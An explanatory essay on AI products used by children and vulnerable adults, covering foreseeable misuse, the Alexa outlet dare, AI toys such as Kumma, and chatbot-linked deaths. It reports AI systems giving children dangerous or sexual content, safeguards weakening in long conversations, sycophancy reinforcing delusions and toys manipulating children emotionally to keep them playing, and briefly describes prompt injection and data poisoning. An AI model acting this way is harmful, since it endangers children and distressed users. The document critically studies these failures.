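# When AI Products Meet Children, Careless Users and Malicious Users

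## Intended use, foreseeable misuse and three kinds of user

AI products reach people their makers did not have in mind. A company builds a chatbot, a voice assistant or a driver-assistance system for certain users and tasks, tests it on examples of those tasks, and releases it to the public. Its users then include children, adults who believe all its output, adults who come to regard it as a friend, and people who enjoy making it fail. Makers of machinery, cars and household goods have faced the same problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their safety standards.

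### What a maker intends and what a maker can predict

A product's intended use covers the users, purposes and conditions for which the maker claims to have designed it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2021), in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*, look for that claim in everything the maker tells the public, including the label, instructions and advertising. If the maker provides no such information, they rely on the use that people would generally expect. On this reading, a company that advertises a homework chatbot with pictures of ten-year-olds could hardly claim that it intended the product for adults, even if it said so in the small print.

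Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of technical terms, takes its wording from a 1999 guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* explains that machine makers start their risk analysis with the intended use and then have to add the foreseeable misuse. CEN and CENELEC say misuse can be predicted from past experience with the same or a similar product, accident reports and common knowledge of how people behave. By that test, a misuse of one company's chatbot becomes foreseeable for other companies with similar chatbots.

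The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC say that makers generally need not design for abuse, except in fields such as security. They define abuse as knowingly using a product unlawfully or deliberately going beyond any reasonable use. For medical devices, the exclusion is broader. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, counts gross negligence as well as sabotage as "abnormal use", and gives the example of a hospital technician who switches off the safety alarms on a respirator.

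This boundary fits AI products badly. A pupil who coaxes an AI maths tutor into swearing does it on purpose, but he breaks no law, and any teacher could have predicted it. Determined attackers will also routinely target a public chatbot, as they do web servers. Whatever the law on foreseeable misuse requires, the chatbot's makers have to borrow from security engineering, which normally assumes bad faith.

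Robustness is how well a system works when its users, inputs or surroundings differ from those its makers built and tested it for. Hardening means changing a product, its limits or its supervision so that unintended use does less harm.

AI researchers often use "robustness" more narrowly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses it to mean worst-case performance even on anomalous inputs. It puts 10 of the 80 safety papers it collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for January 2022 to July 2024 in that category. This definition covers strange inputs but may not cover an ordinary question from an unexpected user. For example, *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), a set of test questions for chatbots that children use, includes a normally worded question about how to fix an electric socket, which is dangerous because a child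 is asking.

### The model and the product

A language model is a trained program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Most people use one only through a product, such as a chatbot. The company that sells the chatbot puts instructions (the "system prompt") before the user's words, adds filters that screen what goes in or comes out, and may add a memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next. It may also connect tools, such as a web search or an image generator. The product's interface has a name, perhaps a voice, and a sign-up page that may or may not ask for the user's age. A guardrail is any instruction, trained refusal or separate filter that limits what the model accepts or produces.

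Failures can start in any of these parts, and testing one part reveals little about the others. Khoo and colleagues put the same 299 questions to six models under four sets of instructions. The first and shortest said only that the model was a teaching assistant for children. The second made it a maths helper for 12-year-olds that should guide them step by step. The third added that it should answer nothing irrelevant, and the fourth added that its replies must be safe and suitable for a 12-year-old. The researchers report substantial variation in how well the models protected children. A safety score from this kind of test measures a model together with its instructions, but not the filters, memory and interface of the product a child would use.

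### One homework chatbot, three kinds of user

Suppose a company sells schools a chatbot that helps 12-year-olds with their maths homework. Its tests would contain fractions, word problems and plenty of wrong answers to correct, but pupils' own prompts would differ from those tests. Khoo and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency interviewed two teachers who had tried chatbots in science classes. The team also read two sets of anonymous logs, one of 282 prompts from a single science class and one of 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot.

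Some users cannot know the product's limits. One teacher recalled a chatbot being asked how to kiss a girl in secret, and thought pupils asked such things because they felt safe with it. In the logs, a child had typed, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A child cannot tell that a program which explains fractions well may be a poor source on what a mother meant, so the question is neither an attack nor careless. There may also be no adult in the room to hear it.

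Other users could know the system's limits but do not check its answers. A father types in his daughter's exercise, gets a confident wrong solution, and tells her that her correct answer is wrong. His input may look exactly like the test questions, but the tests did not cover what he does with the reply. This is overreliance, which means acting on a system's output without the checking that its error rate warrants. Anthropomorphism, which means attributing a mind, feelings or intentions to a machine, can also mislead an equally capable adult. An older student might stay up night after night talking to the maths tutor about being lonely, and a test set of single maths questions includes no conversations like that.

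Other users deliberately try to make the product fail. A pupil might tell the tutor that the teacher has switched off its rules, or hide that claim in a worksheet that classmates will upload. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction from someone with authority. Pupils in the Singapore logs misbehaved more crudely. They swore at the chatbot, tried racial slurs on it and asked how to make illegal acts legal. No fixed list of test questions can cover such attempts for long, because these users change the wording when the first attempt fails.

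The three kinds of user are ways of relating to a product, not types of person, and one 12-year-old can fit all three in an afternoon. The logs had no student identifiers, so the researchers could not even count how many pupils had written them. The product often can't identify who is writing either. A question about building a bomb may come from a curious child or from someone who plans to build one, and the chatbot has to respond to the same words in both cases.

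### Why people treat programs as people

People treated programs as people long before any program could hold much of a conversation. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at MIT that replied to typed English. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and reassembled the pieces using a template. For "It seems that you hate me", the program needed to find only "you" and "me", whatever the word between them. It dropped the opening, swapped the pronouns and put a stock phrase in front, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

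Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about the obvious without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users supplied the understanding in the same way. Weizenbaum found some of them very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he was struck by how simple a program could create that illusion.

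Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. The web page *Weizenbaum's Secretary* quotes his 1967 account, in which she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. That phrase seems too strong for the anecdote, since wanting privacy to write in a diary isn't considered a delusion either. But the anecdote does show that someone can confide in a program even when they know it is a machine.

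At Stanford, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass turned the observation into experiments. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) argued that even people with long experience of computers judge them by social rules, and *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) extended the claim to television and other media. In their best-known experiment, on politeness, a computer presented each student with facts about American culture, gave a test, and then praised its own performance as a tutor. The student rated that performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, much as people tend to answer kindly when someone asks for an opinion of his own work. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described such responses as mindless habits that do not require anyone to believe the computer has feelings.

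The comparison rested on ten students in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 participants and found no difference (5.7 on both machines). CASA stands for "computers are social actors". She thinks the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people become familiar with it. She also concedes that participants may have been polite on both machines because people today may assume all computers share their data. A simpler possibility is that the original study, with only twenty students, overstated the effect. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect while those aged 43 to 51 still do, which is fairly consistent with the familiarity explanation.

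None of this rules out a problem with today's chatbots. The experimenters deliberately removed social cues from their computer, which had no voice or face and called itself "this computer", never "I". Chatbots commonly write in the first person, and many can speak aloud and recall what a user told them last month. Heyselaar accepts that newer technology still draws social responses but expects them to fade. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it lower for intimacy and likability each time. The average user's responses may well fade, but a few people could still grow more attached, and the worry is about them.

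### How far a bad input reaches

A false, foolish or malicious input does more harm the further its effects spread. With ELIZA, the effects mostly ended after one reply because the program discarded its inputs. A homework chatbot with no memory is similar. A pupil who tricks it spoils only his own answer or, at worst, his own conversation.

Memory extends how long a user's input can affect a product's responses. Even ELIZA could store a reworded copy of a sentence containing "my" and print it later, when it found no keyword to work with. A modern AI tutor might store the claim "my teacher lets me see the full solutions", typed as a joke on Monday, and hand over the solutions for the rest of the term. If the pupil's older brother typed it on a shared account, the pupil would bear the consequences of his joke.

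In a system that learns from its users, one person's input can affect everybody. Weizenbaum hoped that a later version of ELIZA would talk with many people and learn something from each. Learning from users also allows data poisoning, in which people supply false or malicious data that changes how the system later behaves. In a badly designed system, a group of pupils who kept marking a wrong method for dividing fractions as helpful could pass that method on to the next class.

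A user's input can also affect someone who never used the product. In the Singapore logs, one student asked the chatbot for a sexual story about someone, presumably another student, and the chatbot wrote it. That person had not agreed to any terms of use and had no settings to change.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, warn

Products can also endanger bystanders. In *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, Laughery and Wogalter discuss a turkey fryer, a large pot of hot oil on a three-legged stand, which can tip over when a child or a dog bumps into it. The owner's manual advises keeping children and pets away. The two psychologists would prefer a stand with a fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base.

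Their preference follows a standard order in safety engineering. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard. If that is not feasible, the designer adds a guard, which may be a physical barrier or a procedure, to keep people and the hazard apart. For example, a punch press that runs only while the operator holds down two switches, one with each hand, keeps fingers out from under the piston, and a prescription requirement keeps a drug from people who have not seen a doctor. Warnings are the third choice. A draft of ISO's machinery standard, ISO 12100, likewise describes risk reduction as an iterative three-step method.

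Warnings come last because they work only if the person at risk notices, understands and acts on them. Most car seats in the United States recline almost flat, and a passenger who lies back while the car is moving loses the protection of the shoulder belt. Manufacturers put a warning in the manual, yet Laughery and Wogalter cite studies in which most people did not know of the danger. An interlock that prevented driving with the seat down would probably work better. Warnings are least effective where people see no risk to begin with, according to the human-factors site Visual Expert.

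These problems also limit the usual warning under a chatbot's text box that it can make mistakes. A young child may not understand the warning, the trusting father no longer notices it, and the prankster is counting on the chatbot to make mistakes. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew she was talking to a machine, so a label saying so would have told her nothing new.

Designers could remove hazards from the homework chatbot by leaving out the image generator or the long-term memory, or by limiting it to the syllabus, as both Singapore teachers wanted. Guards would include a filter on replies and age assurance, which means establishing a user's age by any method, such as self-declaration, identity documents or estimation from behaviour. Classroom arrangements can also serve as guards. One of the teachers saw far more inappropriate questions when pupils worked alone than in groups, where classmates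 would alert the teacher. Both teachers thought reading every pupil's chats by hand was unworkable.

The order applies to AI only imperfectly. Laughery and Wogalter expect a design change or a guard to be fail-safe unless it breaks or someone deliberately tampers with it. A line in the system prompt asking for replies that suit a 12-year-old is not fail-safe, because its effect depends on how a particular model responds to the wording. It is closer to a warning than to a guard. Removing one hazard can also create another. Laughery and Wogalter note that the American ban on chlorofluorocarbons in hair spray protected the ozone layer but made the spray more hazardous to the user. Similarly, a tutor that answers only maths questions will avoid the question about kissing, but it will also turn away the child who asked about being a mistake. That child needs a reply that leads to an adult, so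 the supplier has to plan for the question even if the product is only for maths.

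## Children given dangerous answers: the Alexa outlet challenge and the Kumma toy bear

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge, and it read out a dare involving a coin and a live plug. In November 2025 a consumer group reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear, had told its testers where to find knives and pills and had discussed sex with them in detail. The girl was using Alexa as Amazon intended, and a child who asks a bear where the knives are would not really be misusing it. Alexa repeated text from a web page, while a language model generated the bear's answers, so the two makers had different fixes available.

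### The outlet challenge

The girl and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, were stuck indoors in bad weather. They had been copying physical challenges from a PE teacher on YouTube, such as rolling over on the floor while holding a shoe on one foot. The girl then asked the family's Echo, the smart speaker that runs Alexa, for another challenge. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Alexa Told a 10-Year-Old Girl to Play With a Live Wall*, Alexa replied that the challenge was simple and told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. This can cause an electric shock or start a fire. The girl did not try it.

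The dare had spread on social media about a year earlier. Gizmodo notes that police in Massachusetts issued a warning after two teenagers scorched outlets at their high school. Amazon could therefore have known about this dare, and it could certainly have predicted that an assistant that reads the web aloud would eventually come across one like it.

Alexa had taken the words from an article on a community news site. Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug* reproduces the passage from HuffPost's coverage. Alexa gave the instruction but left out the next two sentences, a sarcastic one about sparks and "instant internet fame" and a warning in brackets, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" The site appears to have since deleted the article.

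Amazon did not explain why Alexa gave this answer, but the error is easy to understand from how such systems usually work. A search engine finds pages that match the request. A program then cuts the pages into short passages, ranks them by how well each fits the question, and passes the best to the speech software. A passage that opens with "The challenge is simple" and continues with an instruction fits a request for a challenge almost perfectly. The warning does not improve that fit, so the ranking does not favor including it. The girl heard only the instruction, without the headline, sarcasm and brackets that a reader would have noticed on the page.

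Longer extracts would not reliably solve this, because a writer may put the warning in the headline or several paragraphs down. The system needed a separate check on whether the passage was safe to read to whoever might be listening.

Amazon replied to Livdahl's tweet a day later and afterwards said it had taken "swift action to fix it". It did not say in that statement whether it had blocked one answer, blocked the website or changed how Alexa chooses passages, so its public claim covers only a single dare. Livdahl decided to switch on the Echo's children's mode.

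A Gizmodo writer gave Google's assistant the same request and got harmless prompts, such as inventing a new national holiday, that looked as if someone had written them for the purpose. A handful of requests is a weak test, but having staff write the challenges in advance would be safer because the assistant wouldn't search the open web for one when a child asked.

### A language model inside a teddy bear

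Talking toys once used prepared lines too. A child talked to Mattel's 2015 Hello Barbie while holding down the doll's belt buckle, and software on the company's servers picked a reply from thousands of lines that writers had scripted. Mattel withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had no script. By default it used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, and owners could choose other models on a web page. OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT but sells toy companies access to its models. The vetting seems light. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, consumer advocates built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms, each in under 15 minutes.

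Those advocates were from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which has published an annual toy-safety report for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys, but one could not hold an internet connection long enough to be worth testing. Only adults talked to the toys, though developmental psychologists reviewed the method. The testers asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, once at the start of a conversation and again in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. If a toy had an age setting, they often set it to five.

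| Toy | Dangerous household objects | Mature topics at the start | Mature topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a plush rocket for ages 3–12 | Mostly refused, but gave a place to find plastic bags | Claimed not to be sure and changed the subject | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3, a robot with a screen for ages 5–10 | Mostly refused, but gave places to find plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the user to an adult | Kept almost nothing in memory, so no long conversation developed |
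| FoloToy's Kumma, no stated age | Gave places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sex explicitly |

Kumma often included a warning with dangerous information. When asked about knives, it named a kitchen drawer and a block on the countertop as places to find them and advised asking an adult for help. Alexa had left the warning out of its answer, but including one is little better for a four-year-old who can reach the drawer. When the testers switched the bear to Mistral Large, a model from another company, it said matches are for grown-ups and then explained in four steps how to light one. That answer did not come from OpenAI's model, so changing suppliers would not by itself have made the bear safe.

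The worst results came from long conversations. In one, a researcher talked about Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, then mentioned the word "kink". The bear listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it brought up teacher-student and parent-child role play without being prompted about either.

Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions the way the researchers did, and one of the researchers was deliberately persistent. The toys also answered the same question differently on different occasions, so Murray and colleagues present the answers as samples and give no failure rate. But a bear can introduce sexual terms to a child who doesn't know them, and the researchers got an answer about knives without persisting.

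OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. A likely reason is that a language model builds each reply from the whole conversation so far. An instruction to keep replies suitable for a child takes up only a few lines at the top of a growing transcript, and after several replies about sex, the model is more likely to produce another.

Miko 3 avoided the problem because it forgets what users tell it, which looks like a defect. A researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, but the robot could not answer. This forgetfulness makes the toy dull, but it also prevents users from gradually steering it towards unsafe answers. Curio's Grok avoided the problem without this limitation. Even in long conversations, it talked cheerfully about Norse warriors dying in battle but would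 not discuss their weapons. A good filter can evidently work for an hour, although Murray and colleagues mention a New York Times report in which an adult pressed another Curio toy harder and got it to reveal where to find bleach and guns.

### Suspension, return and retest

OpenAI's rules on minors apply to every developer, and the company told FOX Business that it monitors and enforces them. In this case, it suspended FoloToy a day after the consumer group PIRG published its report and did not disclose the terms of the suspension, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

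FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and begun a company-wide safety audit, as Matthews (2025) reported in the Washington Times. The bear was back on sale by 28 November, just over two weeks after the report, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) quotes FoloToy's explanation that it had reviewed, tested and reinforced its "safety modules".

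When the bear returned to sale, a parent could not have known whether it had a new model, a new filter or both. Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*, a news summary, mentions new moderation rules and a settings page that offered GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, but neither company had confirmed that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access to its models.

PIRG's November 2026 edition offers some independent evidence. The group tested seven toys and found that Kumma and Miko 3 had improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. Only two of the seven discussed sexually explicit topics, and Kumma was not one of them. But a PIRG associate said in CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* that all seven had given some information about where to find dangerous household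 objects. If Kumma was among the seven, as ConsumerAffairs' account implies, FoloToy had fixed the sexual talk but not entirely the answers about dangerous objects. The underlying models had also changed over the year, so the audit may not explain all of the improvement.

Other companies' toys failed in the same way. The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, both sold for children as young as three, at first responded as if to a child but later lost that context. The Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the Panda's after 30 to 40, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. The Panda also had long-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. Turning it off and on did not restore its safeguards, so a small child could pick up the toy as an adult or older sibling had left it.

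Short tests can also miss such failures because a toy may refuse a question once and answer it another time. When a producer at an Atlanta television station asked the Alilo bunny where the matches were, it refused to answer. On another occasion, a colleague asked much the same thing, and the bunny suggested a kitchen drawer and offered to explain how matches work, as WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* reports.

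### Common Sense Media's 27 per cent

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology, tested three toys for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026): Miko 3 and two plush toys, Curio's Grem and Bondu. Its researchers talked to the toys through accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13, partly by asking set questions and partly by playing freely. They judged 27 per cent of the outputs unsuitable for children, using the organisation's own rubric for age-appropriateness.

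The unsuitable replies differ greatly in seriousness. Bondu accurately explained to a tester posing as a six-year-old why "420" refers to cannabis, which is awkward but unlikely to injure anyone. Miko 3 gave a more dangerous answer to a tester posing as an eight-year-old who liked jumping from high things. The tester mentioned jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. After only three short remarks and no trickery, the robot suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window", and added a reminder to be safe.

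The methodology section does not report how many outputs were scored or whether two people scored each one. More importantly, the percentage depends on what the testers chose to ask. A researcher who asks about drugs and self-harm will get more bad answers than a child who asks for a joke about a lion. Common Sense Media compares its figure with a poll in which only 4 per cent of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the true rate is much higher. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because Common Sense Media measured a share of replies under probing, while the poll measured a share of parents. There is still reason to distrust the parents' figure, because a third of them were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

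The organisation advises against AI toys for children aged five and under. None of its test accounts was for a child that young, so this advice is based on what it says about child development rather than on the 27 per cent figure.

### What is different about young users

A toy has to turn speech into text before any guardrail can check the words. Children's voices are higher than adults' and their pronunciation is still developing, so speech recognisers trained mainly on adult recordings tend to make more mistakes with them. The toys had trouble even with adults. Miko 3 sometimes heard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game for players of 17 and over, and when a PIRG researcher asked it to dance, it talked about the game instead. The robot shows on its screen what it has heard, but that helps only children who can read. Both groups tested with adult voices, so their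 results probably understate how often a toy would respond to something a four-year-old never said.

Young children may also take a toy's claims about itself literally. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, but Common Sense Media says that children aged five and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people, and the toys do little to make the difference clear. When a tester brought up overuse, Bondu replied, "I'm real as your friend". Miko 3 told a PIRG researcher that it would feel "very sad" if he went away, and at other times it responded to an attempt to leave by showing a scared face or offering a new game.

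The best evidence so far from actual children comes from a University of Cambridge study of March 2026, in which researchers watched young children and their parents play with Gabbo, another Curio toy. It was the first such study of an AI toy on the market, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. Gabbo handled turn-taking badly, and the resulting misunderstandings kept the children from getting on with their game. One girl told the toy that she loved it, and a boy called it his friend.

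Children say such things to ordinary teddy bears, so these remarks do not prove confusion, although an ordinary bear never answers. The researcher Goodacre argues that the toy must make clear that it is a computer and has no feelings, which she calls "relational integrity". Her participants did not encounter the clinging behaviour that PIRG's adults had provoked, and Gabbo did not talk about drugs or return the girl's declaration of love.

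It is harder to measure how readily children defer to a toy. A toy sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, and a small child knows little to check its answers against. The ten-year-old in 2021 rejected Alexa's dare, but she was old enough to see the danger. Adults who test the toys by questioning them can learn what a child might hear, but not how many children would act on it.

In a 2024 article whose title begins "No, Alexa, no!", Nomisha Kurian, an education researcher at Cambridge, describes an "empathy gap" in which children readily treat a chatbot as a lifelike confidant, while the program produces friendly language without understanding their feelings or needs. Miko 3's answer about the roof fits her description. An adult who heard an eight-year-old talk about jumping off a bunk bed would picture the child falling, but the robot added more items to the list.

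### The makers' reply and the evidence of benefit

Curio described its guardrails as "meticulously designed" in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* and encouraged parents to monitor conversations. It later told CapRadio that it supports clearer industry standards, including independent evaluation. The Toy Association, the American trade group, points out that every toy sold in the United States must meet strict safety standards. But the federal limits that Murray and colleagues describe concern lead, phthalates, magnets and batteries, so a toy bear could meet them all and still tell a child where to find knives.

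Both groups of critics see possible benefits. Common Sense Media found that the toys could tell personalised stories, answer simple requests and encourage a curious child to ask questions. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in primary-school classes in English as a foreign language. They add that researchers want systems made for particular lessons. A plush toy with a general-purpose chatbot is not such a system, so parents who buy one for learning may get less than they expect. Fitkol's B.B. Hue rabbit, which the company markets as educational, routinely misspelled words such as "apple", according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*.

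### Comparing the remedies

Amazon publicly claimed only to have blocked the one bad answer, which is quick to do. That works fairly well when the answer comes from one web page. A language model has no page to delete and can give the same advice in new words, so a toy maker that blocks only the reported sentence does little to prevent the toy from repeating the advice.

Curated content is much safer because a person approves every line before a child hears it, but it handles unexpected remarks poorly. If a child says she is hurt, a scripted doll may respond with whichever line matches best, unless a writer planned for that case. For the few disclosures that matter most, writers can prepare replies that send the child to an adult.

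There is little evidence that a model made for children would fully solve the problem. Miko's engineers told WSB-TV that the model in their Miko Mini was designed from scratch, not adapted from a general-purpose one. Some months earlier, Murray and colleagues had found "GPT" listed for the same toy on the company's website. Miko may have changed models in between, or the two descriptions may refer to different parts of the product. Leaving sexual material out of the training text should make explicit talk less likely, but any model that can produce a story about cooking will still contain the information that knives are in the kitchen.

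Parental controls such as transcripts, time limits and alerts depend on an adult who reads them and on software that flags the right things. When a tester whose stated age was eight made several remarks about self-harm, Bondu responded properly and alerted the parent account. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and sent no alert. Common Sense Media also found that notifications arrived late and transcripts had missing words. PIRG advises parents to try out a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child. The advice is sensible, but it also shows how much checking the makers have left to customers.

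The remaining option is to remove open conversation from the toy. Parents can now switch off Miko 3's chatbot and keep its preloaded games and stories, and New York and California have passed temporary bans on selling chatbot toys for children. Removing open conversation is the only one of these remedies that eliminates the hazard, as safety engineers use the term, provided the chatbot is off by default. It also seems the best remedy for children under about six, because the documented learning gains come from classroom software and a toy can tell stories without a chatbot.

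## Chatbots treated as friends: Character.AI and ChatGPT

Older children and adults mostly use language models through apps, and some come to treat the program as a friend, partner or therapist. Character.AI openly offers that kind of relationship by letting users talk to characters that they or other users have created. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant for work and study, but people confide in it too. Families of teenagers who died by suicide have sued both companies. Much of what the public knows about these deaths comes from the families' complaints, which are allegations and not findings.

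### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) reports that he had spent his last months in a romantic and sexual role-play relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, told a Senate subcommittee that she had thought he was using "something like a video game". In January 2026 she agreed to settle her suit against Google and Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI. The settlement does not establish whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

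Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm as he wrote them, some with more than 90 per cent confidence. They say ChatGPT never ended a session and nobody alerted them. OpenAI contends that ChatGPT pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. According to Nhando, the parents replied that he could easily bypass those messages and that OpenAI had designed them that way.

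Both numbers could be right. The flags came from a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely a message is to concern self-harm, while the referrals were part of ChatGPT's replies. If so, the product detected a crisis hundreds of times and mainly advised the user to contact someone else. That advice is what safety engineers call a warning, and its effect probably wears off well before the hundredth repetition.

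In its November 2025 court filing, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT, some of which it called unforeseeable, and pointed to its terms, which require minors to have parental consent. But Garcia had sued Character.AI about six months before Raine died, so by then it was foreseeable that a distressed teenager would confide in a chatbot.

### How attachment builds

Four ordinary product features encourage attachment. A persona gives the user a character to talk to, with a name and a manner. Memory lets the program follow up on earlier conversations, such as one about an exam the user was dreading. The program is available at any hour, including when friends are asleep. It also tends to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy that comes partly from how companies train models on users' approval. Each feature has legitimate uses, and a tutoring program would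 be worse with none of them.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot every night that her friends ignored her. The first reply is sympathetic, the twentieth recalls what one of the friends did last week, and the fortieth mentions how much the chatbot values its talks with her. A moderator reading any one of these replies alone would probably pass it. Meanwhile, the girl has stopped texting her friends, and a filter that checks replies individually can't detect that.

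The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died, describes a similar build-up. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Neither word would trigger a filter, so to find such a pattern, a company needs session-level evaluation, which judges a whole conversation or series of conversations rather than each reply alone.

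Long conversations also cause chatbots to fail as the talking toys did, by eventually giving a reply that breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that correctly offers a hotline number when a user mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI later reported progress on both problems. In October 2025 it said its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the updates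 improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 per cent where the signs were spread over several conversations.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores. A model that already answered safely 95 per cent of the time could not do so 50 per cent more often, so the May tests must have been harder or the percentage must refer to something else. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note about suicidal intent could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats, although OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in ordinary conversations.

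### Adults and delusions

Adults have reported similar harm, often involving delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT assured him he was not crazy and supported his belief that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the estate's suit to continue alongside a separate state case for his mother's estate. The judge considered whether the two cases overlapped too much and did not rule on what ChatGPT had done. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a Californian with bipolar disorder also sued in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt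 suicide.

We cannot tell from such cases how often chatbots make delusions worse. People developed paranoid beliefs long before chatbots existed, and someone who is already ill may simply use a chatbot more. But an agreeable chatbot can plausibly do harm that a television cannot, because it responds to what the person believes. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might assume he is joking and respond with curiosity, which could subtly reinforce the belief.

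OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many of the company's users show signs of crisis in a given week. It also compares an updated GPT-5, then the default model, with older models.

| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test, earlier and updated GPT-5 |
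|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people. The true number could be well above or below that. OpenAI compares detecting these cases to testing for a rare disease. If 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, software that catches 6 of the 7 and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users will flag about 16 people, 10 of them by mistake. The categories also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, or how many people it helped. The May 2026 update gave new test results but no new estimate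 of how many users were affected.

The improvement looks smaller in the clinicians' ratings than in the automated test, although the two used different older models for comparison. I trust the clinicians' ratings more.

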